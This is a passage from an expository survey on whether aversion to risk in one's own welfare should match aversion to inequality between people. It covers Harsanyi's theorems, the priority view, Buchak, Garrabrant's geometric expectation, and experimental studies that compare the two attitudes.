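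To find ρ, Dietrich assumes that situations can be arbitrarily good or bad, at least in theory. If utility has an upper limit but no lower limit, it must flatten out as goodness increases without end, so the agent is averse to risk in goodness. The agent seeks such risk if utility has only a lower limit, and is neutral if it has neither limit. A further convention fixes the zero and unit of welfare.

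Applied to u = √m for all positive levels of wealth, the method implies that the agent seeks risk in goodness, because this utility function never falls below 0 and has no upper limit. The agent's goodness is a logarithm of its wealth. If g = ln m, an even chance of ending up with $100 or $1 has an expected goodness of about 2.3, the same as $10 for sure. The agent nevertheless values the gamble at $30.25, so it would choose the gamble over $20 for sure, even though the $20 would give it more goodness than the gamble does on average.

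An agent with u = −1/m has the same logarithmic goodness but the opposite attitude to risk in goodness. Its utility has an upper limit of 0 and no lower limit, and it values the same gamble at $1.98. Dietrich shows that goodness is logarithmic for every agent with constant relative risk aversion. Such an agent is averse to risk in goodness if its relative risk aversion is above 1, and seeks that risk if it is below 1.

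However, these verdicts depend on how utility behaves at extreme levels of wealth. Suppose a third agent has u = √m when it owns at least $1, but u = 1 + ½ ln m when it owns less, with the join smoothed over. It makes the same choices as the square-root agent whenever all outcomes are well above $1. But its utility falls without limit as its wealth approaches zero, so Dietrich's method classifies it as neutral to risk in goodness. We could not tell from gambles over ordinary sums which classification is correct. It is also not obvious that losing one's last cent makes life infinitely bad, as logarithmic goodness implies.

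Dietrich acknowledges that his method reveals welfare only relative to his hypotheses, and that other hypotheses would produce other measures. Still, his proposal shows that a scale of welfare can be derived from choices without Bernoulli's hypothesis. Each such scale needs an assumption about how people respond to risk in welfare, which is what we wanted to find out.

### Evidence from outside the gambles

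One alternative is to ask people to compare differences directly, as Allais did with his questions about inheritances. A person might judge that moving from a shared room to a small flat would improve her life as much as moving from the flat to a house. Enough judgements like this yield a scale for g, provided that they are consistent with one another. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya 2023) describes the conditions for this, which the mathematician Franz Alt first studied in 1936. Under one of them, if going from y to x is as big an improvement as going from w to z, then going from z to x must be as big an improvement as going from w to y. For example, if x, y, z and w have goodness levels of 9, 7, 4 and 2, the first two improvements are both 2 and the other two are both 5.

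These conditions constrain introspective judgements more than the "blorg" house example suggests. If someone's judgements violate them, she has no consistent scale of differences. If her judgements satisfy them, we can compare her scale with her utilities and see whether u is a straight line in g. The judgements might still measure something other than how good her life is, but they don't depend on her choices between gambles.

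Hosoya proves that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and utility on Alt's scale must coincide in some circumstances. In his theorem, the social ranking is a weighted sum of people's utilities on the first scale and also a weighted sum of their utilities on the second. Suppose two people have equal weights and u = √g, where u is von Neumann–Morgenstern utility and g is goodness on Alt's scale. Adding up utility makes a society with 9 and 1 units of goodness exactly as good as one with 4 and 4, but adding up goodness makes the first society better by 10 to 8. The same ranking can't match both sums unless u is linear in g. Hosoya finds this so surprising that he takes it as a sign that one of Harsanyi's axioms is stronger than it looks. Anyone averse to inequality in goodness can instead deny that the social ranking adds up goodness, so the theorem doesn't establish Bernoulli's hypothesis for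 them.

Researchers can also ask about money in situations without risk. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* uses hypothetical choices to estimate several kinds of curvature for the same people, including relative risk aversion, willingness to shift consumption over time, and how much more a dollar means to a poor family than to a rich one. The median values range from 0.6 to 13.2. Curvature is highest for choices involving altruism and next highest for choices involving risk.

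If the question about the two families measured only how quickly the goodness of extra money declines, we could subtract the curvature implied by a person's answer from her relative risk aversion, and the remainder would be due to her attitude to risk in goodness. Since the typical curvature for risk is higher, the remainder would be positive for the typical respondent, contrary to Bernoulli's hypothesis. But the study treats the question as a measure of inequality aversion, and some respondents may have given extra weight to the poor family because it is poor. If so, the goodness of extra money declines more slowly than their answers suggest, and the remainder is even larger.

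The size of the range is harder to interpret. It may mean that people's choices about risk, time and other families reflect different attitudes as well as a common scale of goodness, as Sen and Dietrich would expect, or that there are several scales and nothing makes one of them the measure of goodness, as Greaves suggests. If the measures that don't involve risk agreed closely with each other but gambles gave a different curve, that would be strong evidence that people are averse to risk in goodness itself.

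## Whether possible futures can be treated like separate people

Someone who is averse to risk in her own goodness may not object to inequality in other people's goodness, unless something connects the two attitudes. John Harsanyi gave two arguments that connect them, in 1953 and 1955. Broome (1990) writes in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that making this connection was Harsanyi's original purpose, although Harsanyi also came to see the 1955 argument as support for utilitarianism.

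### Harsanyi's two arguments

In the 1953 argument, an impartial observer chooses between social policies without knowing which member of society she will be. She has an equal chance of being each of them. Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2011), in *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism*, set out Harsanyi's assumptions. When the observer imagines being a particular person, she adopts that person's preferences between gambles, and both she and everybody else maximise expected utility. In a society of n people, she then values a policy at

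(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n,

where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility under the policy. She must also be able to compare being one person in one situation with being another person in a different situation.

Suppose two people have incomes of $90,000 and $10,000, and everyone's utility is the square root of income. The observer makes the same calculation as Atkinson's judge did with 9 and 1, so she finds this society exactly as good as one in which both people have $40,000. Society should therefore be willing to give up a fifth of its total income for equality. If everyone were more cautious about gambling with their own money and had u = ln m, the figure would be 40%. Atkinson left the choice of curve to whoever was judging the distribution, but Harsanyi derived the curve from people's preferences about risk.

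Arrow had already objected to this kind of inference in 1951. *Lessons from economics* quotes his complaint that it would let "the tastes of individuals for gambling" determine how society distributes income. His complaint is strongest if people's caution is partly an attitude to risk itself. If they are cautious only because extra money does them less and less good, their gambles show how quickly that benefit declines, which any egalitarian would want to know.

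The 1955 argument doesn't involve an imaginary observer. Harsanyi stated it in terms of preferences, but Broome restates it in terms of which prospects are better. It has three premises:

- What is better for each person satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- What is better overall satisfies them too.
- If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall, and if one is better for somebody and at least as good for everybody else, it is better overall.

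Broome calls the last of these the principle of personal good. Harsanyi proved that if all three premises are true, we can represent what is better overall by adding up people's utilities, measured on suitable scales.

An example shows why utilities are added. Suppose Ann and Bob each find a utility of 2 for sure exactly as good as an even chance of 4 or 0. We can give both 2, or toss a coin to decide who gets 4 and who gets 0. The two options are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob, so by the principle of personal good they are equally good overall. If it also makes no difference who gets the 4, the two results of the toss are equally good, and by independence the toss is exactly as good as either result. Giving 4 to one person and 0 to the other is therefore exactly as good as giving 2 to each.

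Inequality in utility therefore doesn't matter, but inequality in goodness may. If u = √g for everyone, an even chance of 9 or 1 units of goodness is as good for a person as 4 for sure. By the theorem, a society where two people have 9 and 1 is then as good as one where both have 4. Inequality in goodness must be exactly as bad as risk to goodness. If Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, neither is bad, and the result is Harsanyi's utilitarianism. *Lessons from economics* calls this match surprising, because weighing one person's interests against another's raises questions of fairness that do not arise when one person takes a risk.

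Broome shows that the premises can all hold only if everyone agrees about the probability of every event. If people disagree, no overall ranking can satisfy both expected utility theory and the principle of personal good. People and possible futures therefore get their weights in different ways. We can decide on moral grounds to count everybody equally, but how much a possible future should count depends on how likely it is, and people can be wrong about that.

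### A coin toss and a shared risk

Diamond's objection to independence for society's choices starts from a simple case. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, presents it with two people and a prize worth 4 units of goodness, which only one of them can have:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the prize to Ann | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |
| Toss for the prize | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 4 |

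In this example, a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob gets a prize of 4. We assume that an even chance of 4 or 0 is as good for each person as 2 for sure. Whichever way the coin lands, one person has 4 and the other has nothing, so by independence the toss can't be better than giving the prize to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a chance.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that the standards of rational choice that apply to individuals also apply to welfare economists. His impartial observer also sees no advantage in the toss. If Ann gets the prize outright, the observer has an even chance of being Ann and so an even chance of the prize, which is the same chance the toss would give her. Anyone who prefers the toss must therefore treat a chance of being Ann differently from a chance of heads. That seems reasonable, because the toss would give Bob a real chance of the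 prize, and an imaginary observer's chance of being Ann does not.

Diamond's case concerns people's chances, which Broome once handled by counting unfairness as part of the outcome. Broome uses another pair of prospects, G and H, to distinguish egalitarians from prioritarians by how they view the results. With the same numbers, we can write such a pair as follows:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
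| G | Ann 4, Bob 4 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| H | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 4 |

Suppose a fair coin decides how much goodness Ann and Bob each get. Under prospect G, they both get 4 or both get 0. Under H, they toss for a prize, so one gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each person has an even chance of 4 or 0 either way, but an egalitarian who cares about gaps between people prefers G because it always leaves them equal. Someone with the priority view adds up a concave function w of each person's goodness. The expected total is w(4) + w(0) for both prospects, so she must be indifferent.

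An egalitarian who prefers G has to reject the principle of personal good, since G is as good as H for both Ann and Bob. In a 2015 paper, Fleurbaey questions whether the example distinguishes egalitarians from prioritarians. He argues that someone can value both equality and separability, and so may share a prioritarian's preferences for different reasons.

G is also what we get if we swap people and futures in Diamond's first option. When Ann gets the prize outright, one person has 4 in both futures and the other has 0 in both. Under G, both people have 4 in one future and 0 in the other. If gaps between possible futures were just like gaps between people, these two prospects would be equally good. Four rules that people have proposed give them different values, where the concave function in the last three is the square root:

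| Rule | Prize to Ann | Toss (H) | Shared luck (G) | 2 each for sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average everyone's expected goodness | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Take the square root of each person's expected goodness, then average across people | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Take the square root of each person's actual goodness, then average across people and futures | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Find the equally distributed equivalent in each future, then average across futures | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

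The first rule, Harsanyi's, gives no weight to the unevenness in any of the four prospects. The second gives extra weight to people whose prospects are poor, so it supports Diamond's view of the coin. Grant and colleagues describe an impartial observer who follows a rule of this kind. The second rule's weakness is that it ranks the toss equal to giving both people 2 for sure, even though it ranks both possible results of the toss below 2 each. Fleurbaey makes the same objection with an example about climate change. Suppose that either the high latitudes or the low latitudes will suffer, and that in both cases well-being will be much more unequal than before. If nobody's expected goodness falls, the rule counts this change as harmless, although it will count the result as a disaster whichever latitudes suffer.

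Only the third rule, the priority view, gives weight to unevenness while treating people and futures the same way. It therefore prefers a sure 2 each to G, the gamble in which Ann and Bob share the same luck. Fleurbaey finds that hard to justify, because Ann and Bob end up equal whichever way the coin lands, and both find the gamble just as good as the sure 2.

Fleurbaey therefore proposes the last rule. It treats a risk that everyone shares as if one person were taking it, and penalises unevenness only between people. But it is separable across futures and not across people, so we may have to know how well off past generations were to choose a policy for future ones. It also ranks the fair toss no higher than giving the prize to Ann. Averaging it with the second rule would rank shared luck above the toss and the toss above giving Ann the prize, but Fleurbaey warns that the mixture has the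 defects of both rules.

### One person's risk and two people's claims

If an agent faces an even chance of 9 or 1, only one of the two futures will happen, so nobody will have 9 while somebody else has 1. Egalitarians who object to one person being worse off than another therefore have nothing to object to when an agent takes a risk alone. The agent's risk aversion can't be aversion to this kind of gap, though it can still resemble priority for the worse off.

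A person who risks ending up with 1 does so for her own chance of 9. Before the coin is tossed, we can justify the gamble to her by pointing to what she may gain, whereas we can't justify making Bob worse off in this way if all the gains go to Ann. But if the gamble goes badly, she has only 1, and her earlier chance of 9 doesn't compensate her. Her prospect of gain is therefore a reason to let her decide how much risk to take, but it doesn't show that she ought to be risk-neutral.

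The difference between people and possible futures is clearer in questions of fairness. When two people need the same treatment, each has a claim to it, and whoever allocates it has to decide between them. But a person choosing between treatments that would help her in different circumstances has no rival whom her choice could wrong.

The best-known case for this contrast comes from *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve 2009). A young adult learns that she will soon develop either a slight impairment or a very severe one, and that both are equally likely. She can take one of two treatments in advance. One would cure the slight impairment, and the other would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one. If both treatments would raise her utility by the same amount, she can reasonably be indifferent between them, and a stranger deciding for her has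 no reason to favour either.

Now suppose one person will certainly develop the slight impairment, another will certainly develop the very severe one, and we can treat only one of them. Most people think we should help the person who would be worse off, even though the benefits are the same size as before.

The priority view can't account for both judgements. Suppose the very severe impairment has a utility of 2, the severe one 4, the slight one 7 and full health 9. If a prioritarian uses the square root of utility, helping the worse-off person adds √4 − √2, or about 0.59, and curing the other adds √9 − √7, or about 0.35. In the case of the single young adult, the prioritarian multiplies both numbers by a probability of ½, and so must again favour the treatment for the very severe impairment.

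Using a different scale of goodness would not avoid this. If curing the slight impairment does more good than the other treatment, and the young adult is indifferent only because she is averse to risk in goodness, a prioritarian could share her indifference by giving w the same shape as her utility function. But with the same w, he would also be indifferent about which of the two people to treat. Anyone who is indifferent in the one-person case and favours the worse-off person in the two-person case is weighing people differently from possible futures, whatever scale they use. The example is therefore better evidence about the analogy than the miser's behaviour in the first section, which we could redescribe by changing the scale.

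*Lessons from economics* objects that these judgements conflict with Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that the two kinds of weighing match. Otsuka and Voorhoeve seem to accept all of the theorem's premises at various points without saying which one they would give up. McCarthy follows Diamond in giving up the premise that what is better overall satisfies expected utility theory, and develops a version of the priority view that applies to people's prospects. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz instead rejects the principle of personal good. He holds that we should weigh a person's possible futures one way when we ask what is better for her and another way when we ask what is better overall.

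In his 2012 reply to Otsuka and Voorhoeve, Parfit defended giving priority even when our choice affects only one person, and distinguished the benefits people can expect from the benefits they actually receive. If the impairment turns out to be very severe, the young adult will be badly off, and on the priority view it will matter more that she got some help, even though her impairment might have been slight. Porter argues in *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) that the priority view is a plausible response to the fact that people are separate, even if it gives less weight to the unity of a single life.

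This reply is consistent, but it means we should sometimes override a person's choice for the sake of a possible future she has already taken into account. Suppose full health has a utility of 9.5 instead of 9. Curing the slight impairment then has the higher expected utility, and the young adult prefers it. The prioritarian's gain from the cure is √9.5 − √7, about 0.44, which is still less than the 0.59 from the other treatment, so he would give her that treatment instead. No one else benefits. He can say that her preference concerns prudence and his judgement concerns morality, but it is odd for concern about her alone to require giving her a worse prospect.

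### Buchak on choosing for strangers

Buchak keeps much of the analogy without requiring people to be as averse to risk in their own lives as they are to inequality. She writes that we can understand an agent's risk function as a measure of "distributive justice among one's 'future possible selves'", since it determines how much the agent will give up in its better possible futures to improve its worse ones.

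Buchak's *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2017) returns to the observer who doesn't know which person she will be. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance. Unlike Harsanyi, he thought that people behind the veil could not assign probabilities to being particular members of society, and that they should choose the arrangement whose worst position is best. Buchak accepts Harsanyi's equal probabilities and his comparisons between people, but replaces expected utility with her own rule.

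She compares a policy that gives everyone a utility of 4 with one that produces these shares:

| Share of the population | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 |
| 29% | 6 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 1 |

The average utility under the uneven policy is 4.01, so Harsanyi's observer narrowly prefers it. Rawls would compare the worst positions, 1 and 4, and choose the even policy. An observer with the risk function r(p) = p² values the uneven policy at

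1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 ≈ 3.10,

so she also chooses the even policy. Unlike Rawls, she would accept some loss to the worst-off people if others gained enough.

Buchak thinks that many attitudes to risk are reasonable, so this doesn't yet tell us how cautious the observer should be. To settle that, she considers how we should choose for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you don't know whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave a spasm moderately painful but mildly relieve a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks he could reasonably choose either for himself, but that you should choose ice for him unless you know he would take the risk. Her principle is that when we don't know a person's attitude to risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable one.

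The observer behind the veil must adopt this attitude too, since she is choosing for everybody. She therefore gives extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off than others. Buchak calls the result relative prioritarianism. The rule is formally egalitarian, because how much a person's interests count depends on how others fare, but Buchak denies that gaps between people are bad in themselves. In *Relative Priority*, a later defence, Buchak also denies that being worse off than others is itself bad.

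On this view, we have to justify a distribution to anyone who could have done better under an alternative. Buchak calls the shortfall a disappointment, and thinks it needs more justification when the person who suffers it is worse off. This answers part of the objection that only one future becomes actual. A person who ends up in pain can ask why we didn't apply ice, even though no other version of her is free of pain. She is complaining about what she could have had, so she doesn't need to compare herself with someone better off.

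Her theory also accommodates the judgements about the two impairments. Without treatment, the young adult has an even chance of a utility of 2 or 7. For a stranger who uses r(p) = p², helping with the very severe impairment raises the value of the young adult's prospects from 3.25 to 4.75, while curing the slight one raises it only to 3.75. He should therefore help with the very severe impairment if he knows nothing about her attitude to risk. If he knows that she maximises expected utility, he should defer to her and be indifferent between the treatments. When the two impairments will affect different people, he can't defer to one person about what the other should sacrifice, so he must favour the worse-off person.

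Buchak reports that subjects in a study by Eric Nord counted the interests of the worst off about five times as much as those of the best off, but that most were not correspondingly cautious about their own health. She expects this difference because most people will be less cautious than the most cautious reasonable person.

Much depends on whether that person should set the standard for everyone. A doctor who chooses ice for a thousand strangers may leave them in more pain overall than one who chooses heat, and most of them might have preferred heat. Buchak accepts that knowing what the majority would choose isn't enough to justify imposing the risk on someone who might refuse it. Those who find this too strict can adopt a milder standard, which gives a weaker preference for equality. On any version of her view, how averse an agent should be to inequality depends on the attitude to risk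 we should adopt for people whose wishes we don't know, not on the agent's aversion to risk in its own life.

### The geometric expectation

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on theories of rational agency, has proposed another way to combine people's interests under uncertainty. It uses the geometric expectation, which multiplies possible values together instead of adding them. If a quantity takes the values x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its geometric expectation is

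x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ.

When all outcomes are equally likely, the geometric expectation is the geometric mean. The logarithm of the geometric expectation of wealth m is the ordinary expectation of ln m, so an agent that maximises the geometric expectation of its wealth also maximises expected utility with u = ln m. It violates none of the axioms as long as its wealth can't fall to zero.

Garrabrant's rule departs from expected utility because it uses a different kind of average for people than for futures. We first work out each person's ordinary expected utility, then take the geometric expectation across people. If two people count equally and have expected utilities U₁ and U₂, the value of the prospect is √(U₁ × U₂). Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking, so we don't need a common unit for comparing people, but we do need a zero for each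 person. John Nash used the same product in his theory of bargaining.

In Diamond's case, giving the prize to Ann has a value of √(4 × 0) = 0, while the toss has a value of √(2 × 2) = 2. A lottery can therefore rank above all its possible results under this rule, which is impossible under expected utility theory.

Garrabrant illustrates the conflict with independence by describing a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California that he would like much more than either, while Alice would find California about as good as Boston. The following utilities fit the story:

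| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 9 |

If California is not an option, Atlanta has a value of √(4 × 1) = 2 and Boston has a value of √(2 × 4), about 2.83, so they choose Boston. Now suppose there is an 80% chance that Bob will get the job, in which case they will move to California. They need a plan for the 20% chance that he doesn't get it.

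- If they plan on Atlanta, Alice's expected utility is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 and Bob's is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4, so the plan has a value of about 4.21.
- If they plan on Boston, Alice's expected utility is 2 and Bob's is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8, so the plan has a value of 4.

They choose Atlanta, so adding the same 80% chance of California to both options has reversed their preference, which violates independence. If they added up their utilities instead, they would prefer Boston in both cases, by 6 to 5 without California and 10 to 9.8 with it.

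If Bob doesn't get the job, the couple would choose Boston if they were starting afresh, so it seems that someone could charge them a penny to switch from Atlanta. Garrabrant answers that they won't want to switch, because they still count the futures in which Bob would have been very happy in California and regard Atlanta as Alice's fair share of the plan. Machina answered the earlier argument about plans in a similar way.

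But Bob has lost the job and can't go to California. He is moving to the city he likes least because he would have been happy in a future that didn't happen. A friend who cared about how the couple's lives actually go might think Bob deserves more consideration now because of his bad luck. If we applied the geometric average to their actual utilities in each future and then took the ordinary expectation, they would choose Boston whenever they couldn't go to California. That would restore independence, but they would lose the benefit of sharing chances as well as results.

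Another way to restore independence is to redescribe the outcomes. Living in Atlanta after Bob has had a good chance of California can be a different outcome from living there when he never had one. The couple can then prefer Atlanta to Boston if Bob had that chance, prefer Boston if he didn't, and still maximise expected utility. Fairness gives them a reason to distinguish the two outcomes, so the redescription seems to pass Broome's test.

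The new descriptions have to include how large Bob's chance of getting the job was, as in Stefánsson and Bradley's proposal, because with the utilities above, Garrabrant's rule favours Atlanta only if that chance was higher than 25%. If it was 10%, planning on Boston has a value of 3 and planning on Atlanta about 2.62. The couple must also care about that chance after they know he didn't get the job.

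Some defenders of expected utility deny that a couple has preferences at all. On this view, Alice and Bob have agreed on a procedure for settling a conflict, and a fair procedure need not satisfy axioms meant for a single agent. Garrabrant thinks an individual may reasonably treat her different desires as Alice and Bob treat each other. Someone who wants both adventure and a quiet life might favour the quiet life in one future because her desire for adventure is so well satisfied in another. Her desires then take the place of Alice and Bob, while she still averages over her possible futures in the ordinary way. The reason for violating independence was fairness to Alice, and it applies to this person only if a desire can be treated unfairly.

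## Experiments that measure risk aversion and inequality aversion separately

Harsanyi's impartial observer is exactly as averse to inequality as people are to risks in their own lives. Buchak expects most people to be less cautious about their own lives than about how society distributes benefits. Economists have asked people about both attitudes to test whether the two match.

### Imagined societies and lotteries

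Someone who picks the more equal of two societies without knowing her place in either may only be avoiding the risk of a low income. To find out whether she values equality itself, we have to remove that risk. Suppose she knows that she would earn $50,000 in an unequal society and $48,000 in a more equal one. If she chooses the more equal society, she gives up $2,000 for greater equality, and her dislike of risk can't explain the choice. Similarly, a lottery that affects nobody else separates her attitude to risk from her attitude to inequality.

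Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson‐Stenman (2005), in *Are People Inequality‐Averse, or Just Risk‐Averse?*, measured risk aversion and inequality aversion by asking people to choose between lotteries and between imagined societies. The median respondent's relative risk aversion (the Arrow–Pratt measure multiplied by income) was between 2 and 3. Someone with a constant value in that range would value an even chance of $90,000 or $10,000 the same as a sure $14,000 to $18,000. If everyone had this level of risk aversion, Harsanyi's observer would give up about two-thirds of the total income of a society where half the people have $90,000 and half have $10,000 to make incomes equal.

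Most respondents were also willing to pay to live in a more equal society. In Carlsson and colleagues' model, social welfare can therefore fall when a rich person gets richer. But people may want to live in an equal society because they expect it to be safer or friendlier, in which case their willingness to pay partly reflects self-interest.

Women and left-wing voters were more averse than others to both risk and inequality, which suggests that the attitudes have something in common. A larger survey found only a weak connection. Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, asked over 3,000 people about risk, income inequality between people and income inequality over time, and found that their attitudes to the three were only weakly correlated. (The first author is Giles Atkinson, not the Anthony Atkinson of the inequality index.)

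### Gambling with life satisfaction

Both surveys concern income, so people may have been cautious only because extra money does them less good the more they have. Life satisfaction is closer to what we have called goodness. If another $1,000 does a rich person little good, her satisfaction hardly rises, so a satisfaction scale already reflects the diminishing value of money. Someone who is still cautious about gambling with satisfaction may be averse to risk in goodness.

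In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 people in the UK. Respondents read descriptions of five lives that differed in career, relationships and health, and rated each for satisfaction from 0 to 10. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

In the personal task, respondents imagined a medical decision in which they could have one of these lives for sure or gamble between a better one and a worse one. The chance of the worse life started at 1 in 2 and fell in steps, to as low as 1 in a million, until the respondent accepted the gamble. In the social task, they imagined being a policy-maker who could give everyone the same life or make some people better off and others worse off. The policy would affect them too, but they didn't know whether they would gain or lose.

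If a respondent is indifferent when the chance of the worse life is p, then in terms of utility the loss is

λ = (1 − p)/p

times as large as the gain. A value of 1 means that she is neutral, and higher values mean more aversion. Cooper and colleagues estimated p as the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the highest chance she accepted and the lowest she refused. Someone who refused 1 in 2 but accepted 1 in 5 has a λ of 2.2, and someone who held out for 1 in 10 has a λ of 6.1.

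The median λ was 2.2 in every personal choice. In the social choices it was 6.1 when nobody could die and 30.6 when some people might. The typical respondent would risk a worse life if a better one were about twice as likely, but when nobody could die, would let a policy make one person worse off only if it made about six others better off. In the choices that didn't involve death, 79% of respondents were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality. Cooper and colleagues report that 73% were more averse to inequality than to risk, although the heading in their table implies that this includes people who were equally averse to both. The two attitudes were correlated (0.62), so people who took more risks themselves also tended to accept more inequality. Unlike Carlsson and colleagues, Cooper and colleagues found no link between either attitude and politics.

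Cooper and colleagues used these attitudes to calculate what amounts to Atkinson's equally distributed equivalent for life satisfaction in the UK. Average life satisfaction was 7.45. The equivalent was 6.99 when they used the average of people's utility curves for personal risk, and 6.53 when they used the average of the curves for inequality.

We can't conclude from a personal λ of 2.2 that people are averse to risk in goodness, because the steps between the five lives may not be equal. Going from a life rated 6 to one rated 4 may be a bigger change than going from 6 to 8, even for someone who rates the lives in even steps. Broome would use the gambles themselves to measure how big each change is. But no new measure of goodness could make 2.2 and 6.1 equal, because both come from comparing the same two changes between the same lives.

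The gap could still come from something other than a dislike of inequality. Cooper and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been careful in the social task because they were choosing for strangers and didn't know what they would want. Buchak recommends this kind of caution. The personal task also always came first, and the two tasks used different medical settings.

### The same gamble with shared or opposite luck

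A cleaner test keeps a person's own gamble fixed and changes only what happens to someone else. Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, did this with 158 subjects at a university in Lima, whose earnings depended on one randomly chosen decision. Each subject divided a budget between two securities, which paid out in different states, each equally likely. Subjects could guarantee their payment by holding equal amounts of both, or take a risk to get a higher average payment.

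In the first version, an anonymous partner always received the same payment as the subject. In the second, the partner received what the subject would have received in the other state, so any risk led to inequality. The subject's prospects were the same in both versions, and so were the partner's, but subjects chose the safe option 51% more often in the second version.

This is the same contrast as in the previous section, where Ann and Bob could either share their luck or toss for a prize. The Lima subjects behaved more like the egalitarian, who prefers shared luck, than like the prioritarian, who is indifferent.

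Other people react in the opposite way. Clist, D'Exelle and Verschoor (2024), in *Risk Taking With Social Consequences*, ran a similar experiment with 320 people from villages in eastern Uganda. Each subject chose one of eight lotteries for herself and a partner, from 7,000 for sure to an even chance of 22,000 or nothing. About two-fifths took more risk when one won only if the other lost than when both won or lost together, about a third took less, and a quarter took the same amount.

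Clist and colleagues call this group inequality-seeking, but they also suggest that its members may be averse to risk in the pair's total winnings rather than fond of unequal payments. If the partners have opposite luck and both choose the riskiest lottery, one of them is certain to win 22,000. If they split it, each gets 11,000, which is more than the safe lottery pays. Where people expect winners to share, this can be safer than a gamble in which both may win nothing. However, only a slim majority of subjects responded the same way with two different partners.

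Abásolo and Tsuchiya measured attitudes to inequality and to shared risk in the same people. For *Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income* (2019), interviewers asked 414 people in Spain about a community of 1,000 that faced a loss. In the basic option, everybody lost two weeks' income. In the unequal option, half the people, chosen at random, lost between three and six weeks' income and the others lost nothing. In the risky option, there was a 50% chance that everybody would suffer the larger loss and a 50% chance that nobody would lose anything. Another set of questions replaced lost income with weeks of serious illness.

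Respondents were more averse to inequality than to shared risk for income, but more averse to shared risk for health. On the question about unequal illness, 46% preferred inequality and 44% were averse to it. An agent with the same attitude to unevenness across people and across possible futures would not show this reversal. Abásolo and Tsuchiya speculate that Spain's economic crisis in 2012 had made people more sensitive to income inequality.

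### Sharing chances

People also care about how equal their chances are. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which a subject sets her own and another person's chances of winning a prize they can't share. As in the case of Betty, Veronica and the balloon, an expected-utility maximiser would be willing to randomise only if she were indifferent about who got the prize.

*Social Preferences under Risk* (Saito 2013) reports an experiment in which Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni offered 60 subjects one euro for themselves, one euro for the Red Cross, or a coin toss between the two. A quarter chose the toss, but some of them may have been indifferent, which a single choice can't rule out. Feldman and López Vargas gave each subject 28 such decisions with different payments, so indifference is a much less likely explanation. Depending on the measure, between 50% and 60% of their subjects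 consistently gave their partner a chance of the better payment. These subjects seem to have strictly preferred the lottery to either of its results, as Diamond did in his coin-toss example.

Saito's model allows a person to care about equal chances and equal results at the same time. Let x be her payment and y the other person's. She values a certain pair of payments at

U(x, y) = x − α × (amount by which she is behind) − β × (amount by which she is ahead),

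where α measures envy and β measures guilt. She values a lottery at

V = δ × U(average payments) + (1 − δ) × (average of U),

where δ is the weight she gives to equal chances. Suppose that α = 1, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, and that the prize is worth 1. Keeping it has a value of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and giving it away has a value of −1. A fair toss gives each person ½ on average, so its value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.42. She therefore prefers the toss to both of its possible results. With δ = 0.8 the toss is worth only 0.34, and she keeps the prize.

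According to this model, people who care more about equal chances should also tolerate more risk. Feldman and López Vargas tested that prediction and found no support for it, so a person's willingness to share chances did not reliably predict how she handled risk.

These experiments can show that people's attitudes to risk and inequality differ, but not whether a rational agent's should. More than half of the Lima subjects violated the independence axiom, as did nearly half of Allais's respondents. Harsanyi could regard the results as a common mistake, and Diamond as a sensible response to fairness. Slovic and Tversky asked people to defend their choices in Allais's problem after hearing the arguments on each side, but nobody asked the Lima subjects to do this.

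### Stakes, framing and the choice of model

Respondents in the British and Spanish studies made hypothetical choices, and people may express more concern for equality when it costs them nothing. This can't explain all the differences, because the subjects in Lima chose with real money at stake. But one experiment with real payments found no difference.

Frignani and Ponti (2011), in *Social vs. risk preferences under the veil of ignorance*, studied 192 students in Alicante. In each of 24 rounds, a student chose one of four pairs of prizes. Some students chose behind a veil of ignorance, where they were equally likely to get the higher or the lower prize and another student would get the other one. Others faced the same prizes as a private lottery. Frignani and Ponti assumed that students valued each pair at

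average prize − γ × standard deviation,

and estimated that γ was 0.347 behind the veil and 0.316 in the lottery. If the prizes were 10 and 0, these students would value the pair at about 3.3 behind the veil and 3.4 in the lottery. The difference in γ was not statistically significant, so risk aversion alone seems enough to explain the choices behind the veil.

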